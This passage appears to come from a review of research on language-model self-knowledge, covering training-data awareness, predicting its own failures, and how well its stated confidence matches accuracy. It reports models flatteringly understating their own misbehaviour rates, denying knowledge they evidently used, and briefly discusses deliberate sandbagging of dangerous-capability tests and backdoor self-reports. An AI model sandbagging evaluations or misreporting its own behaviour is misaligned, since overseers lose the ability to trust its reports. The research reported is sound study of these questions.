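Qian and colleagues also compared what models knew with what they claimed to know. They gave each model several possible values for a fact such as inflation in June 2023, and listed each value twice, once with "I know this value" and once with a statement that it was guessing. They excluded numerical questions that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's figure. On the remaining questions, where guessing at random would be right about 27 per cent of the time, GPT-5 picked the right value 76 per cent of the time. Across the whole set, it claimed to know 38 per cent of the answers. When it said it was guessing, it was still right 61 per cent of the time.

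Some of those denials may be reasonable. Choosing the right price from four is easier than recalling it, and a person who picked the right one because it looked vaguely familiar might also call it a guess. But the denials would badly mislead a researcher who used them to find out which facts were missing from GPT-5's training.

GPT-5's claims were also easy to change. When the researchers told it to predict a value as if it were the end of the previous month, the share of answers in which it claimed prior knowledge fell from 39 to 1 per cent, while its accuracy barely changed. This shows that a model can stop claiming to know something while still using it. It doesn't prove that the self-report was false, because the instruction invited the model to play a part.

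Developers' stated training cutoffs look fairly reliable for the newest models. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on financial facts from each month and identified the first month in which accuracy had fallen to its lower level. That month matched the stated cutoff for Claude Haiku 5.5 (June 2026) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (March 2026). For GPT-6 Astra, it was June 2026, compared with a stated cutoff of 30 April. The gap was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, with a stated cutoff of February 2026 and a measured one of June.

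A developer can put the correct date in the instructions that the model receives at the start of every conversation. The model will then usually give the right answer when asked, but it will be quoting the developer.

### Whether a model has seen a text

A user might also show a model a passage and ask whether it was in the training data. For the model to answer truthfully, its internal state would have to differ between texts it trained on and texts it didn't, and that difference would have to affect its reply.

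Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) found evidence of such a difference in *From Representation to Readout*. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two open models to separate training texts from others. For Qwen2-7B and Wikipedia text, the best classifier had an AUROC of 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. The two groups of texts came from different periods, so differences in style or subject could have helped separate them, but a classifier that saw only the words did substantially worse. For the second model, Tülu 3, the best scores on two sets of post-training data were only 0.55 and 0.61.

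Dai and colleagues then studied how much of this information reaches a model's output. They trained models on some maths problems and held back others. At each layer, they measured how well a simple classifier could predict the next token of a written solution from the model's internal activity, and how well the model's own output layer could do so from the same activity. Any difference between the two is information present at that layer that the model isn't yet using.

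Training directly on the solutions to some problems improved both measures more for those problems than for the held-back ones. The researchers also tested methods that use reinforcement learning to make a model reveal its training data by reconstructing it. These methods weakened the model's predictions overall, but less for problems it had trained on. The information available inside the model changed about equally for both groups, so the methods mainly changed what reached the output. A text can therefore leave a trace in a model that its ordinary output only partly shows.

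In another experiment, researchers gave Qwen2-7B maths problems and rewarded it almost entirely for correct final answers, without showing it the written solutions. Its accuracy on 64 problems used in training rose from 14.1 to 17 per cent, while its accuracy on 64 others fell from 13.2 to 8.8 per cent. The probabilities it gave to the written solutions, which are the usual evidence of training, still distinguished the two groups no better than chance. With so few problems the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result suggests that a model can learn from a problem without giving its written solution a higher probability.

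The researchers did not ask the model in any of these tests whether it had seen a text. The results suggest that a truthful answer is possible in principle, at least for some texts. But a model that gives a text a higher probability because the text was in its training data could still write "I have not seen this before", just as GPT-5 picked correct share prices while denying that it knew them.

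### Habits and methods

Models do better at describing some of their own behavior. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models, including GPT-4o, on examples of a habit without describing it. A model trained on examples in which the assistant always took the riskier of two options later described itself as bold and risk-seeking when asked about its attitude to risk. A model trained to write insecure code stated that its code was insecure. Some models could also report that they had a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, although they usually couldn't name the trigger.

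The models can't have copied these descriptions from the fine-tuning data, because it didn't contain any. Training on risky choices may instead strengthen a general tendency towards risk, which affects both the model's choices and its descriptions of itself. Atkinson and colleagues' experiment with fictitious shoppers fits this explanation, since accurate reports there seemed to share some mechanisms with the choices.

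These reports still don't reveal where a habit came from. When a model trained on examples of gambles describes itself as bold, it has not identified that data as the source.

A model's account of how it reached an answer can be much less accurate. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One process estimated the sum while another, running in parallel, worked out from the 6 and the 9 that it must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

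The tracing method uses a simplified copy of the model, so it may miss some steps, and Claude 3.5 Haiku is now an old model. But the example shows how a model's process and its description of that process can come from different training. The model learned to add by being penalized for wrong sums, and learned to describe addition from text in which people explain carrying. Ordinary training never compares the description with the calculation, so nothing corrects the description if the two differ.

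The risky model's habit and its description of that habit could also have been separate, but they changed together. A broad tendency can show up in many kinds of output, including what a model says about itself, while the two parallel steps in a sum seem to affect only the sum. This would explain why models can describe what they tend to do better than how they do it, although two studies of different models can't establish a general rule.

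Users can also check one kind of statement much more easily than the other. Anyone can test the statement that a model likes risk by offering it a series of gambles and counting its choices. But the model's answer can't confirm that it carried the 1, because the answer is 95 either way. Checking that requires access to the model's internal activity.

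## Can a model predict where it will fail?

Failing at a certain kind of task is a tendency, and models can describe some of their tendencies quite well. If a model could also predict its failures before starting a task, it could use a search tool, decline the task, or give the user a specific warning early enough to save them time.

### Estimates before the attempt

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chances of solving each of 1,140 short Python programming tasks. The prompt warned that predicting success and then failing would lead to "a very costly mistake". The models attempted the tasks in separate conversations. Some newer models can reason at length before they reply, but the researchers switched this off because it would have let the models solve a task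 before estimating.

Every model was overconfident, meaning its average estimate was higher than the share of tasks it solved. But most had an AUROC above 0.5, so they tended to give higher estimates to the tasks they could solve.

More capable models were not generally better at predicting where they would fail. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose, and discrimination seemed to improve. Most Claude models still discriminated less well than several Llama and GPT models, but the Llama and GPT families showed no trend. General ability rose within all three families, so something else, perhaps post-training, probably explains why only the Claude models showed one. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025.

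### Nine contracts

In the second experiment, each model played a contractor who received nine offers of programming work, one after another. For each offer, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. An accepted job earned a dollar if the code passed every test and lost a dollar if it didn't. The model then received the result, and all its earlier jobs stayed in its input, so it could learn from them. Each model went through 512 of these sequences.

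The researchers chose the jobs so that half were within the model's ability. The average profit on each contract was therefore

expected profit = ½ × (share of solvable jobs accepted − share of unsolvable jobs accepted)

A model that accepts everything earns nothing on average, and so does one that declines everything. Perfect predictions would earn 50 cents a contract.

The formula shows why discrimination isn't enough. Suppose a model accepts any job it thinks has more than a 50 per cent chance of success, and its estimates are 90 per cent for every solvable job and 80 per cent for every unsolvable one. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but it accepts every job and earns nothing. If experience lowers all its estimates by 35 points, to 55 and 45 per cent, it accepts only the solvable jobs and makes the maximum profit, although it is no better at telling the jobs apart.

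Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved in roughly this way. By the fifth contract it accepted about half of the jobs, and its profits rose, although its AUROC did not. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many jobs as before and made almost no profit. GPT-4.5 and the other Claude Sonnet models also learned to earn much more, mostly by accepting fewer jobs, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. No model fully corrected itself, and even on the last contract every model's average estimate was above 50 per cent.

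Barkan and colleagues then examined whether each model's decisions made sense given its estimates. A rational contractor accepts a job only when the chance of success is above some threshold, which may depend on how much the contractor has already earned. They fitted a threshold to each model's decisions at each level of profit, and nearly all the decisions were consistent with these thresholds.

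The thresholds also reveal how much a model's choices weigh losses against gains. At the threshold p, a contractor with profit w is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

where u(w) is the value of having profit w. The scale is arbitrary, so one can set u(0) to 0 and u(1) to 1. If a model with no profit accepts only jobs it rates above 70 per cent, then 0.7 + 0.3 × u(−1) = 0, and u(−1) is about −2.3. Losing a dollar counts for 2.3 times as much as gaining one. For every model tested, the value rose with profit, as it should for a rational contractor, and the choices were averse to risk. This is why some models declined many more jobs after only a small drop in their estimates.

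The models' decisions were therefore roughly rational, but overly high estimates reduced their profits. Barkan and colleagues take this as support for the view that models report their confidence reliably. However, the models wrote each estimate just before the decision, in the same reply, so the decision may have followed from the number already written, whatever the model's internal state.

Overconfidence could help people who test models for dangerous abilities. A model that deliberately aimed for a low score would need to predict which questions it could answer. If it overestimated its ability, it would score lower than intended. Barkan and colleagues think the shortfall would probably be large enough to notice in the models they studied.

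### Estimates during a long task

A contractor can usually judge better whether a job will work out once the work has started. Barkan and colleagues tested whether the same is true of models. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems in existing software, but lost one problem to a technical fault. The model could run up to 70 commands on each problem. It estimated its chance of eventually succeeding after every command, and again after submitting its work.

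All ten models were overconfident, and only GPT-4o, the weakest, became much less overconfident as it worked. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their discrimination improved at first and then fell below where it had started, because their estimates rose quickly on the problems they would solve and later rose gradually on the ones they wouldn't. Only four models, all from OpenAI, discriminated significantly better after submitting than after their first command. The researchers had expected models that reason at length to do better than the others, but they did about as well or worse.

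Other work has found similar results for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using tools. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents predicted 77 per cent success and achieved 22 per cent. Estimates made before the task tended to distinguish successes from failures better than those made in an ordinary review of the finished work, though the difference was not always significant. Asking the agent to look for bugs in the work instead gave the best calibration. Ordinary review may do worse because the agent sees a long record of steps that all seemed sensible when it took them.

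Late estimates may be more useful when the task is to find something. *Last Step Matters* (2026) studies agents that answer difficult research questions by searching. These agents often switch from one line of search to another, and their stated confidence predicts failure much better after the final switch. Before then, the estimate may concern a line of search that the agent is about to abandon. But a user watching the agent can't tell which switch will be the last.

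People have these failings too. Barkan and colleagues cite a study of trivia questions and hand-drawn pictures in which models generally told their right answers from their wrong ones about as well as people did, or better.

### Knowledge of itself or of AI in general

A model can predict some of its failures without knowing anything about itself. In the contract experiment, Barkan and colleagues drew the jobs from two pools: 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed. (GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out later and used slightly altered versions.) Any model that knew which tasks are hard for language models could therefore have predicted its own results, or another model's, perfectly.

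Comparisons between models suggest that much of what looks like self-knowledge is of this kind. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), models predicted whether their own answers and other models' answers were correct, and they had no consistent advantage in judging their own. In *Masked by Consensus* (2026), researchers trained classifiers to predict a model's correctness from internal activity. On full sets of questions, classifiers that used the model's own activity did little or no better than classifiers that used another model's. When two models get mostly the same questions right, a classifier can predict one model's correctness from the other's activity.

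Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, included this comparison in a larger study of how well models predict their own behavior. They used nine existing evaluations, on topics including knowledge, demographic bias, lying under pressure, breaking company policy and blackmail. Each evaluation measures how often a model does something under a range of conditions. The sycophancy evaluation, for example, measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a multiple-choice exam question when a user insists that a different answer is right. Each condition is a different exam subject.

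The researchers asked each model to predict its rate in every condition and correlated the predictions with its measured behavior. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly with the behavior, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated. The study tested six small or medium-sized models and three frontier models from 2026 (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). It counted each frontier model twice, with and without extended reasoning, which makes 12 entries in total.

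| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The same question about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model, given its own measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 |
| A different model, given the same rates | +0.28 |
| The model, given the exact test items | +0.24 |
| The same question about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
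| What other models predicted about themselves from the items | +0.35 |
| How other models behaved, without asking any model anything | +0.53 |

Plain self-report was almost useless for predicting a model's behavior. Showing a model the exact items helped, but the resulting +0.24 isn't evidence of self-knowledge, because the model's answers predicted its own behavior just as well when researchers showed it the same items and asked what capable AI agents in general would do. Similarly, a passenger who predicts that they will sleep badly on a night flight may know only that most people do.

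The average of other models' predictions did better still, but averaging reduces random error, which probably gave it an advantage. A fairer test compares each model's predictions with its own behavior and with that of every other model. If the predictions came from self-knowledge, they should match the model's own behavior better than they match other models' behavior. The correlations were +0.27 with the model's own behavior and +0.25 with that of the others.

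Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models answer questions about themselves by applying a general theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about AI. Such a theory would not have predicted the results of the experiments in which models trained to take risks described themselves as bold, because the researchers had deliberately given those models an unusual habit. The two findings could both be right if a model can report a strong, distinctive tendency but is poor at detecting smaller differences between itself and competing models.

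The frontier models were not detectably better at self-report than the small ones. The estimated gain was +0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so a moderate improvement is still possible. This comparison used only four of the nine evaluations because some frontier models almost never misbehaved in the other five, which left too little misbehavior to predict.

### A flattering bias

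Asking a model about itself did change its answers in one way, by making them more favorable. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description of the situation predicted rates for themselves that averaged 15 percentage points lower than those they predicted for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when they were given the exact items. On the knowledge evaluation, where a high rate is good, models predicted higher scores for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it carries less weight than the comparisons they had planned.

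Given a description of the sycophancy test, Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would abandon a right answer 0 per cent of the time in every subject. The researchers found similar blanket denials in an evaluation of whether agents misuse tools under pressure, where the models' predictions for themselves were on average 42 points too low. In that evaluation, the models still gave graded answers when asked about AI agents in general. They evidently had some relevant knowledge but left it out of their replies when the question said "you".

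A user who wants to know how often an assistant gives in to pressure may get a more accurate answer by asking about AI assistants in general.

### Why the result says little about ability

These findings are weakest on the matter closest to factual caveats, which is where a model will get answers wrong. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the variation in each evaluation was specific to a model:

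model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's behavior and the average behavior of the other models, and c is the highest correlation possible given the random error in the measurements. If the other models predict the model's behavior as well as that error allows, r equals c and the share is zero.

For the knowledge evaluation, which measures accuracy in each exam subject, the share was about 0.04. The models had lower accuracy in the same subjects, so "How well would you do?" and "How well would an AI agent do?" had nearly the same right answer. The two kinds of prediction therefore had to score about equally well (+0.43 and +0.40 with the exact questions), even for a model with excellent self-knowledge.

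When the models had only a description of each subject, their predictions barely tracked their actual accuracy (+0.06). Each model's accuracy did closely track the average accuracy of the other models (+0.83), so the models could have learned which subjects were generally difficult. They did better when asked to choose between two subjects (+0.29). An assistant's unprompted remark that it is less reliable in law than in biology is therefore weak evidence about either subject.

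At the other end of the scale, up to 97 per cent of the reliable variation was specific to the model in evaluations of how often an airline assistant broke the airline's rules and how often it passed a customer to a human. Questions about the model itself had a small advantage when it saw the exact items. The correlations were +0.11 compared with −0.09 for breaking rules, and +0.22 compared with +0.02 for passing customers on. But each correlation rests on only seven conditions per model, and the model saw only the start of what could become a long conversation.

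Across all the evaluations, predictions made from the exact items contained a little information that the other models' behavior did not, with a correlation of +0.12 after controlling for that behavior. Some of this could be self-knowledge, but it could also be general insight into the items that the other 11 entries happened not to share.

### Predicting an answer

The best-known evidence that models have privileged access to themselves comes from an earlier paper, *Looking Inward* (2024). Binder, Chua and colleagues asked models to predict features of their answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of a reply or whether a number would be even. The models had to predict these without first writing out the reply. Without training, they did about as well as always guessing the most common result, so the researchers fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior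 and trained other models on the same examples.

Each model then predicted its own behavior better than the other models could. On new kinds of task, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent on itself, and Llama scored 36.6 per cent on GPT-4o. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behavior did not close the gap.

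In a second experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it further on 1,000 replies from another model. The training contained no questions about hypothetical behavior. Afterwards, GPT-4o's predictions had shifted with its behavior, matching the new behavior 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behavior 21.7 per cent.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that such an advantage could come from differences between the two models, without introspection. Two models with different training will be good at predicting different things. The swap between Llama and GPT-4o rules out one model simply being the better predictor, but it doesn't rule out every other difference as the cause.

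Binder and colleagues suggest that the model works out what it would say and then reads off the second character. This would explain why the models failed when the hypothetical reply was long. For example, they could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, presumably because they cannot work out something that long before writing the first word. The models' advantage in predicting themselves also disappeared when they were asked whether a model would change its answer under pressure. Llama predicted this correctly for itself 74.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted it correctly for Llama 76.5 per cent of the time.

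Even if a model could predict its own answers perfectly, it could not tell from those predictions which answers would be wrong. It might correctly predict that it will give 1931 as the year a bridge opened, but not detect that the year is wrong. Binder and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that whether an answer is true depends on the world, which the model cannot access directly. A sign of how firmly the model holds the answer could help.

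### Answer or delegate

Animals can't report their confidence, so psychologists let them skip difficult trials and see which ones they skip. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts this method in the Delegate Game. The model either answers each question or passes it to a teammate, and the aim is for the team to get as many right as possible. The model has already seen how the teammate did on similar questions. It never has to state its confidence, so it can't succeed by reciting a learned phrase about its limits.

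Ackerman tested 17 models on difficult science questions and obscure factual ones. He first recorded which questions each model got right on its own. A model with access to its own confidence should answer the questions it can and delegate the rest. But it could also judge difficulty from surface features of the question, so he controlled statistically for topic, length and, for some models, the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer, among other things.

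With these controls, many models still delegated questions they had got wrong more often than those they had got right. The effect was weak, with correlations of at most 0.3, and few models showed it on all four sets of questions. It was generally stronger in newer models.

The figures are low partly because confidence is an imperfect guide to correctness, so a model could base its choices on its confidence and still choose badly. Ackerman therefore also compared the models' choices with the entropy of their earlier answers, which is high when a model spreads its probability about evenly over several options. The correlation between choices and entropy reached almost 0.5 for the best model. Models don't have access to their own output probabilities, so Ackerman infers that they use an earlier internal signal related to those probabilities.

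The models made poor use of whatever signal they had. Surface cues often influenced their choices at least as much as that signal did, and nearly 30 per cent of the cues that mattered influenced them in the wrong direction. Several models tended to delegate questions with numerical answers, even though they did better than average on them. Some models, GPT-5 most of all, rarely delegated even when the teammate had a perfect record. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever helped its team beat the better of its two members, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

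In a companion test, the Second Chance Game, Ackerman told models that their previous answer to a question was wrong, without showing them that answer, and asked for a different one. To succeed, a model must predict what it would have said and avoid it. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4.1 did this better than random guessing or other tricks could explain, and no one had trained them for it. But even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

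The Delegate Game is better evidence of self-knowledge than a model's remarks about itself, because the model has to act on its confidence. But it doesn't fully answer Blandfort and Pawar's objection, because the controls cover how hard a question looks and how hard people would find it, and a question can be easy for people but hard for every language model. The game tested models from 2024 and 2025, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. If the upward trend has continued, current models would do better at it.

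### Recognising an unanswerable question

In *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in 18 models. After a model answered a difficult question, they asked it whether it thought it knew how to solve the problem, yes or no. The score is the share of questions on which this judgment matched whether the answer was correct. A weakness of this measure is that a model that gets 20 per cent of the questions right would score 80 per cent by always saying "no", which is as uninformative as a general caveat.

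The task is one of 15 in the benchmark. Li, Xu and colleagues compared the models with 36 engineers, doctoral students and high-school students on a smaller version of the benchmark. The best model scored slightly above the human average overall, but most models scored well below people on the tasks about their own thinking and knowledge. These models, too, date from 2025 or earlier.

A plain "no" doesn't explain why the model can't answer, and the right response depends on the reason. If the question is ambiguous, like the one about the 2023 World Cup, the model should ask for clarification. It should search if the question is clear but the model never learned the answer, such as the year a bridge opened. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, call the first case data uncertainty and the second model uncertainty. Their benchmark, UA-Bench, tests whether models can tell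 the two apart, using more than 3,500 questions from six datasets of factual and reasoning problems.

Even the strongest of the 18 models tested struggled to do this reliably, and models that answered more questions correctly were not necessarily better at it. A model that confuses the two cases might ask the user to clarify a clear question about the bridge, or search the web for a single winner of "the World Cup" and confidently report one from the wrong sport.

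## How far does stated confidence depart from accuracy?

A model has no answer to judge before it starts a task, but once it has answered, for example by saying that a bridge opened in 1931, it only has to judge whether that answer is right. Researchers can measure its confidence in the answer in several ways, and frontier models do well on some tests of that confidence and very badly on others.

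### Three ways to get a confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. Anyone can ask any assistant to end its answer with a number from 0 to 100, or ask for the number in a second message. This number is the model's stated confidence.

Researchers can measure a model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to its tokens, instead of asking the model to state it. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter "B" is the model's confidence in answer B. This method requires the model's weights or a service that returns the probabilities, and companies often withhold both for their best models. Free-text answers are harder to score because the model divides its probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "1931", "In 1931" and "It opened in 1931". To avoid this problem, researchers can show the model its own answer, ask whether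 it is true, and read the probability of the token "True", a measure they call P(True).

The third method is to ask the same question several times in separate conversations and see how far the answers agree. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures agreement in meaning. A program groups the answers that mean the same thing and, in the simplest version, computes

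semantic entropy = −Σ p_c ln p_c

where p_c is the share of answers in group c. If ten answers all give 1931, the entropy is 0, however they word it. If seven give 1931, two give 1932 and one gives 1928, it is 0.80. Ten different years would give 2.30, and so would ten differently worded statements of the same year if the program compared only the words.

Anyone who can ask a model the same question repeatedly can use this method, but it takes much more computing power. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that resampling on difficult reasoning tests takes 100 times as much.

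### Findings from 2022 to 2024

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that language models could often judge whether their own answers were correct when asked in a suitable format. OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) showed that post-training could damage calibration. On multiple-choice exam questions, the pretrained model's token probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but the match was much weaker after post-training.

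*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier papers on stated confidence. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that the confidence assistants stated could be better calibrated than their token probabilities. Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of methods and found that models were systematically overconfident, that the prompt made a large difference, and that no method was best in every case.

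### Small models on hard questions

The largest recent gaps come from small models. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and examined five of them most closely. One test used MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions with ten options each. The models' stated confidence on these questions was 60 to 78 points higher than their accuracy and 25 to 60 points higher than their token-probability confidence.

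| Model | Accuracy | ECE of token probabilities | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 15.7% | 49.7 points | 78.3 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.9% | 31.5 points | 67.3 points |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 19.2 points | 60.8 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.7% | 8.5 points | 62.5 points |
| Mistral 7B | 27.5% | 12.5 points | 70.7 points |

Llama 3.2 3B's token probabilities were fairly well calibrated, but its stated confidence was far too high. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's internal signal of accuracy is almost unrelated to the confidence it states, which may explain the difference.

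These gaps are weak evidence about frontier models, mainly because the five models answered so few questions correctly. A model can overstate its accuracy by up to 84 points if it is right 16 per cent of the time, but by only 10 if it is right 90 per cent of the time. On four easier tests, the small models' stated confidence was generally about as well calibrated as their token probabilities, and sometimes better.

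*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small assistants, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether or not they are right. Some larger models state a much wider range of confidence levels.

### Frontier models on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic subjects, created by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. Scale AI runs the models itself, asks them to state their confidence in every answer, and publishes a calibration error alongside accuracy. This error resembles ECE, but Scale AI squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more.

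On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* ranking, the most accurate model with a published calibration error was right 54.8 per cent of the time and had an error of 39 points. The model with the lowest error, 20 points, was right 46.5 per cent of the time. Wikipedia's article on the benchmark lists Scale's figures for several other models as of May 2026, and an earlier version lists those from August 2025.

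Adding a model's calibration error to its accuracy gives a rough estimate of its average stated confidence. Han and colleagues published the true averages for four OpenAI models, and the estimates are within three points of them.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy plus error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 12% | 71 | 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 47 | 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 72 | 94 |
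| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46% | 51 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 50 | 75 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44% | 38 | 82 |

In all three families, the newer model has a much lower error, but judging by the last column, none appears to state lower confidence than the older model. The gap narrowed because accuracy rose. Users are therefore wrong less often when they trust a confident answer, but this doesn't show that the newer models are better at recognising their mistakes.

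The test probably makes models look more overconfident than they are in everyday use. Its creators accepted a question for review only if several frontier models had failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, had done no better than chance. This removed questions that the models of the time answered confidently and correctly. Some of the official answers are also wrong, so a model that confidently gives the right answer can look overconfident. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that about 30 per cent of the text-only chemistry and biology questions had wrong official answers, and the test's creators partly replicated its findings.

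### A low error from meaningless numbers

OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a calibration error of 34 points on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 83 for its predecessor o1. Han and colleagues at Scale AI tested whether o3 was really better at judging its answers. They replaced each model's stated confidence with a random number from 0 to 100 and recalculated the error.

| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Calibration error | Error with random confidence |
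|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34 | 36 |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57 | 39 |
| o3-mini | 13.4% | 96% | 80 | 42 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83 | 45 |

The confidence levels o3 stated were hardly better calibrated than random numbers. They were spread almost evenly over the scale, and the researchers saw no clear relation between o3's confidence and its accuracy. Its calibration error was lower mainly because it stated lower confidence on average, and any reduction in confidence reduces this error on a test where nearly every model fails. A user who checked o3's least confident answers first would have found wrong answers at about the same rate as by checking at random.

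o1, o3-mini and o4-mini did much worse than random numbers, which are already a low standard. Scale's ranking doesn't include AUROC, so readers can't tell whether newer models have the same weakness as o3. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* lists miscalibration on this exam among the six tests in the organisation's index of risky model behavior. A model could improve its score on that test by stating lower confidence in every answer.

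### The same confidence on easy questions

Han and colleagues also gave the same models GSM8K, a set of simple maths problems on which they all score about 97 per cent. The model o1 stated an average confidence of 100 per cent and had a calibration error of 4 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, its calibration was far worse because its accuracy was 88 points lower while its average confidence was only 7 points lower.

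The pattern was reversed for o3, which was underconfident on the simple problems. It stated an average confidence of 84 per cent, and its error was 24 points. All four models stated lower confidence on the harder test, which shows some sensitivity to difficulty, but they lowered it far too little.

A single calibration figure for a model means little without the model's accuracy on the same questions. For example, a developer could truthfully advertise o1 as calibrated to within 4 points without reporting its accuracy.

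### When a wrong answer costs more than no answer

Another way to test confidence is to let the model act on it. AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. The stakes are the same as in Barkan and colleagues' programming contracts, with a point gained for a right answer, a point lost for a wrong one, and no change for declining. A model should therefore answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. The index runs from −100 to 100, and a program that declined every question would score 0. When the test came out in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

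Scores have risen a lot since then. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 in November 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 33 in spring 2026. By September, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6 Astra first with 44. In a later ranking, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.

The index is roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it can be used with accuracy to estimate how often a model guessed. In the Artificial Analysis figures from spring 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57 per cent, but an index of only 20. It must have answered about 37 per cent of the questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered about 6 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered slightly fewer questions correctly, but its index of 33 means it answered at most 23 per cent wrongly.

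Claude Fable 5.1, one of the best models on this test, later reached 68 per cent accuracy with an index of 46. These scores imply that it answered about 22 per cent of questions wrongly, roughly twice the 10 per cent it declined or partly answered. Much of the rise in the top scores has come from models knowing more.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which measures how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it did not answer correctly. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate in September 2026, at 1 per cent. A model that small can answer few questions correctly, so it presumably declined nearly all of them. A low hallucination rate is impressive only in a model that also answers many questions correctly.

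### A test on which frontier models do well

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, found much better stated confidence in some frontier models. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions, kept them private, and put them to 15 models three times. The questions come in four kinds:

- spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it
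- calculations in which one rounding error gives a plausible wrong answer
- the exact word at a given place in a famous book
- "unknowable" facts, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

They scored the models with the Brier score, the average of (q − y)², where q is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected penalty for stating q is

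p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is zero only when q equals p, so a model gets its best score by stating its true chance of being right. Someone who guessed at random among four options and always stated 25 per cent confidence would score 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing with honest confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had by far the worst score, 0.367, although it was one of the newest models. Larger models beat smaller ones from the same generation, and GPT-5 did better at standard or high reasoning effort (0.117 and 0.121) than at low effort (0.141).

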